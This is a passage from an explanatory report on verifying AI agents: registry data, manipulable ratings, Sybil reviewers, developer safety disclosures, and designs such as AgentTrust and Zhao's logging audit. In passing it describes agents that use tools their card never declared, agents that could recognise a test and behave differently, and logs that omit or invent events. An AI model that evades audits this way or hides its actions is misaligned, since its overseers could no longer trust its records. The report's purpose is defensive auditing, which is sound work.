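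Many of the empty registrations have innocent explanations. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and nearly half of all agents came from transactions that registered several at once. Platforms sometimes register identities in bulk and hand them out later. An account associated with the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received. Reserving a name is legitimate, but anyone who counts registrations as working agents will badly overestimate how many there are.

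Many of the files also share the same descriptions. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 agents had usable descriptions, but there were only 14,530 distinct texts. The 50 most common texts accounted for 77% of the agents.

### Ratings that anyone can buy

An average rating is informative only if reviewers measure the same thing. Reviewers in these registries could enter almost any number under any label. Some reviewers on Base recorded an agent's revenue, typically around $1,600, in the field where others gave scores out of 100. Reviewers on Ethereum used the label "reachable" both for yes-or-no answers and for ratings.

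A single review can also overwhelm all the others. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would then take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating. The median fee for posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two.

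On Base, the median amount agents had received in payments was 70 cents. This was 259 times that fee, but still so small that few people had much to gain from a fake rating at the time. The low price of fake ratings will matter more if agents begin to use these scores for larger purchases.

In defence of the standard, its designers warn against averaging everyone's reviews. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on outside services that do so. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this but say the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet. At least one service, Helixa, ignores the raw averages and calculates its own scores for agents on Base. Those scores help only the people who use Helixa.

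Hardly any reviews came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Some honest reviewers might have omitted it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a common type of digital-dollar payment to anyone. Only 6.2% had. The others could have used a free service or paid in another way, but paying customers are unlikely to have written most of these reviews.

### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

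The standard stops an agent's owner from using the registered address to review the agent, but the owner can still post a review from a new account, or wallet. One person posing as many is called a Sybil attack.

A new wallet needs money for fees, and the blockchain records where its first money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same account, including across blockchains. The percentages of flagged reviewers come from this method. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 of only 76 reviewers were flagged, or 59.2%.

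A shared funder suggests that one person controls the wallets but doesn't prove it. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. But a cryptocurrency exchange can send money to thousands of unrelated customers from an ordinary account, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. Measuring how often the method wrongly links unrelated people would require testing it on wallets whose owners are known.

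In the largest groups, reviewers' wallets rated many agents in turn, reusing the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these patterns look more like automated seeding of reputations than independent reviewing. The reviews clearly look automated, but an honest monitoring service that tested agents every hour would also leave repetitive reviews.

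The flagged reviews didn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had other reviews, they raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, the median change was close to zero.

The abstract's claim that these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior" is therefore too strong, because the funding evidence doesn't support it for every wallet. The evidence of coordination is good for the largest groups but weaker for a reviewer who merely shares a funder with others. Even if nobody meant to deceive, a thousand ratings from wallets that one person controls should count as one opinion, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's disciples.

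Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each funder's influence and tying reviews to completed payments. Requiring payments would help less than it seems, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the fees. They also propose that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if a dispute succeeds, which avoids that problem but requires someone to judge disputes.

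### The missing registry of checks

The third registry, for independent checks, was not running on any of the three main networks during the study. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, describes it as running only on test networks while a working group finished its procedure for hardware attestation. 0G Labs (2026) reported that the standard's official code repository added 0G's network on 11 June with only the identity and feedback registries. Nillion, which offers checks for the standard, describes its service as running on a test network. It is unclear whether the registry has opened on a main network since then.

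Opening the registry wouldn't settle what its entries mean. In the 2025 draft, a validator returns a number from 0 to 100. The validator could be a program that verifies a cryptographic proof, a committee that reruns the agent's task, or a single organisation that everyone has agreed to trust. A score of 100 from a trusted organisation might be only an endorsement. Rerunning a task is a check, but a language model can give different answers to the same request, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the first answer was dishonest.

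### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Outsiders often know little about how well-known companies' agents were tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It covered 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety and evaluation fields (56%) had no public information.

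Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents. There was no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and only three had documented third-party tests: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Nine developers' products had capability test scores, but often no safety results.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the agents, so an empty field could mean that a company ran no tests, kept them private or published them where the researchers didn't find them. The index is a year old, and some of the products have changed since.

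Developers often test the underlying model but not the agent they build around it. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only one with public information in all eight safety fields.

Business software companies more often point to data security certificates. HubSpot, which sells tools for building agents, reported that a firm called PacketLabs had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results, so customers can't tell what PacketLabs attacked or whether it got in.

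Six agents imitated an ordinary person's browser when visiting websites. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. For most of the agents, then, a website couldn't do even the signature step in the translation example.

### Four ways to label evidence

Several designers want agents to carry labels that distinguish one kind of evidence from another. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes three tiers for agents. An agent can reach Tier 1, called "Verified", without anyone watching it work. Its operator must supply an intact software package with valid certificates and must also prove control of a web domain, have the agent's registration recorded in a public log, or prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address.

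Hood's draft gives agents a behavioural score from 0 to 1, separate from the tier, and says that nobody should confuse the two. A Tier 1 agent might have a score of 0.30 because it has behaved badly, while an agent whose operator has only claimed an affiliation might have 0.85. The draft doesn't specify how to calculate the score, because Hood leaves that to competing providers, as lenders leave credit scoring to credit bureaus.

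The word "Verified" is still a poor choice for a proof of identity, especially since language models can give weight to a source's label. Tier 1 also makes an agent eligible for financial transactions. The draft weakens the label further by requiring the server to report any tier declared in an agent's identity document, even if the registration record contains a different one. An operator could therefore declare Tier 1 for an agent registered in a lower tier. A recipient could discover this by checking the registration evidence, but the draft allows recipients to act on the reported tier alone.

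In *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), an agent labels each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation. A program then compares the claim with its recorded source, reasoning or reference case and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The name comes from classical Indian philosophy, where it refers to the means of gaining valid knowledge.

This design handles agents' skills better than a tier does. Kadaboina treats an agent's statement about its own ability as a citation with weak support, because the agent is its own source. A third party's test of the ability counts as a measurement with strong support. However, verifying a citation only means confirming that the source contains the quoted words. If the translation agent cites its own card for the claim that it deletes documents, the citation can be "verified" because the card contains that sentence. The design also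 relies on sources being honest.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that compares an agent's card with its behaviour. For an agent that looks up current weather, the tool sends some requests that fit the card, such as the weather in Paris, and some that clearly don't, such as scheduling a meeting. It also sends requests that are nearly in scope, such as how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model rates the replies from 0 to 1, and if the tool can access the agent's internal records, it also checks which other programs the agent used.

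The records can expose behaviour that an agent's replies don't show. The agent might answer a request outside its scope with "I can only help with weather-related queries" after using a program that its card never mentioned. In that case, AgentTrust gives it an overall score of zero. The agent might also answer a question about today's weather in Tokyo from memory. That answer could sound right but be useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

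AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and Red Hat acknowledges that the language model doing the rating may share the agent's weaknesses. An agent with dozens of rarely used tools is harder to test because the test requests may never trigger some of them. If the operator's own software writes the internal records, it could leave out unfavorable entries.

The fourth design, by Zhao, starts with the claim to be checked. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the operator and auditor must agree on the policy, the actions and period covered, the records they need and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". If the verdict is "undecidable", the auditor must name the missing record.

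### Testing "every external action is logged"

The designs give very different help with a claim that many companies might make about their agents, that every external action is logged.

| Design | What it could do with this claim | What a good result would show | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood's tiers | Confirm the operator's identity or registration | Who is making the claim | Early draft with no reported tests |
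| Pramāṇa | Compare the claim with a named source | The source supports it, though the source may be the operator | Software tests and a formal check of its rules, but no trial in a regulated business |
| AgentTrust | Send requests and examine what the agent does | The agent behaved as declared on those requests | Working software, announced without accuracy figures |
| Zhao's method | Compare the log with an independent record | The log has no gaps among the actions that the other record covers | Mathematical proofs and an invented case, but no test of the method |

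The formal check of Pramāṇa covered 38,563 possible states of the system and found no violations of its rules, such as the rule that each claim is issued only once. Kadaboina also ran a pilot with 100 programming problems, in which groups of language models looked for bugs. The pilot examined the alternative to Pramāṇa, and Kadaboina says the pilot doesn't validate Pramāṇa's design.

Zhao sets the most demanding standard for the logging claim. Each log entry must include the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient, and an identifier that links the entry to a second record. The agent's team must not control the second record, and every relevant action must pass through the system that keeps it, such as the company's mail gateway for emails. The auditor then looks for entries that appear in only one of the two records.

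If the gateway shows even one email that the agent definitely sent but didn't log, the claim is false. If the two lists match entry by entry, the claim is supported for emails that went through the gateway. A match doesn't cover payments or web forms, and it can't rule out emails sent by another route.

Zhao's proof shows why the log alone can't support the claim. An agent that sent three messages and logged two could leave exactly the same log as an agent that sent only those two. The claim is false for the first agent and true for the second, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart.

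An experiment that Zhao cites found the same weakness in practice. Researchers tampered 28 times with records from the software that ran an agent, either leaving out events or inventing them. A chain of fingerprints inside the software's own log detected none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software detected all of them.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes measuring coverage as the share of expected events that have a confirmed record. If a company's procedures required 500 external actions in a month and records confirm 480 of them, coverage is 96%. If an auditor took the expected number from the log instead, the calculation would omit the 20 missing actions and coverage would appear to be 100%. The model is conceptual and untested, and even full coverage wouldn't rule out actions that nobody expected.

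Remote attestation could show that the approved logging software was running, which is useful if engineers have tested that software well. An auditor could also borrow AgentTrust's approach and ask the agent to send harmless emails to an address the auditor controls, then check the log for each one. If the agent randomly failed to log one email in 100, 50 test emails would have only about a 39% chance of revealing the problem, or less if the agent recognised the test.

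Zhao's method still requires trust in whoever writes the second record. The proofs assume that this writer is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. The mail gateway may meet these conditions for a company's internal auditor, but not for an outside customer, because the company owns both the gateway and the agent and could alter both records.

The law won't settle such claims by itself. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the requirement will extend to others in August 2028. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would support a particular claim. A company could have the required logs and still be unable to show that they are complete.

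Private information can also leak from the second record. Zhao suggests storing only the fields needed for the verdict and limiting who can see them and for how long. For emails, that could mean keeping a fingerprint of each attachment instead of the attachment. The auditor could still match the two lists without reading anyone's documents.
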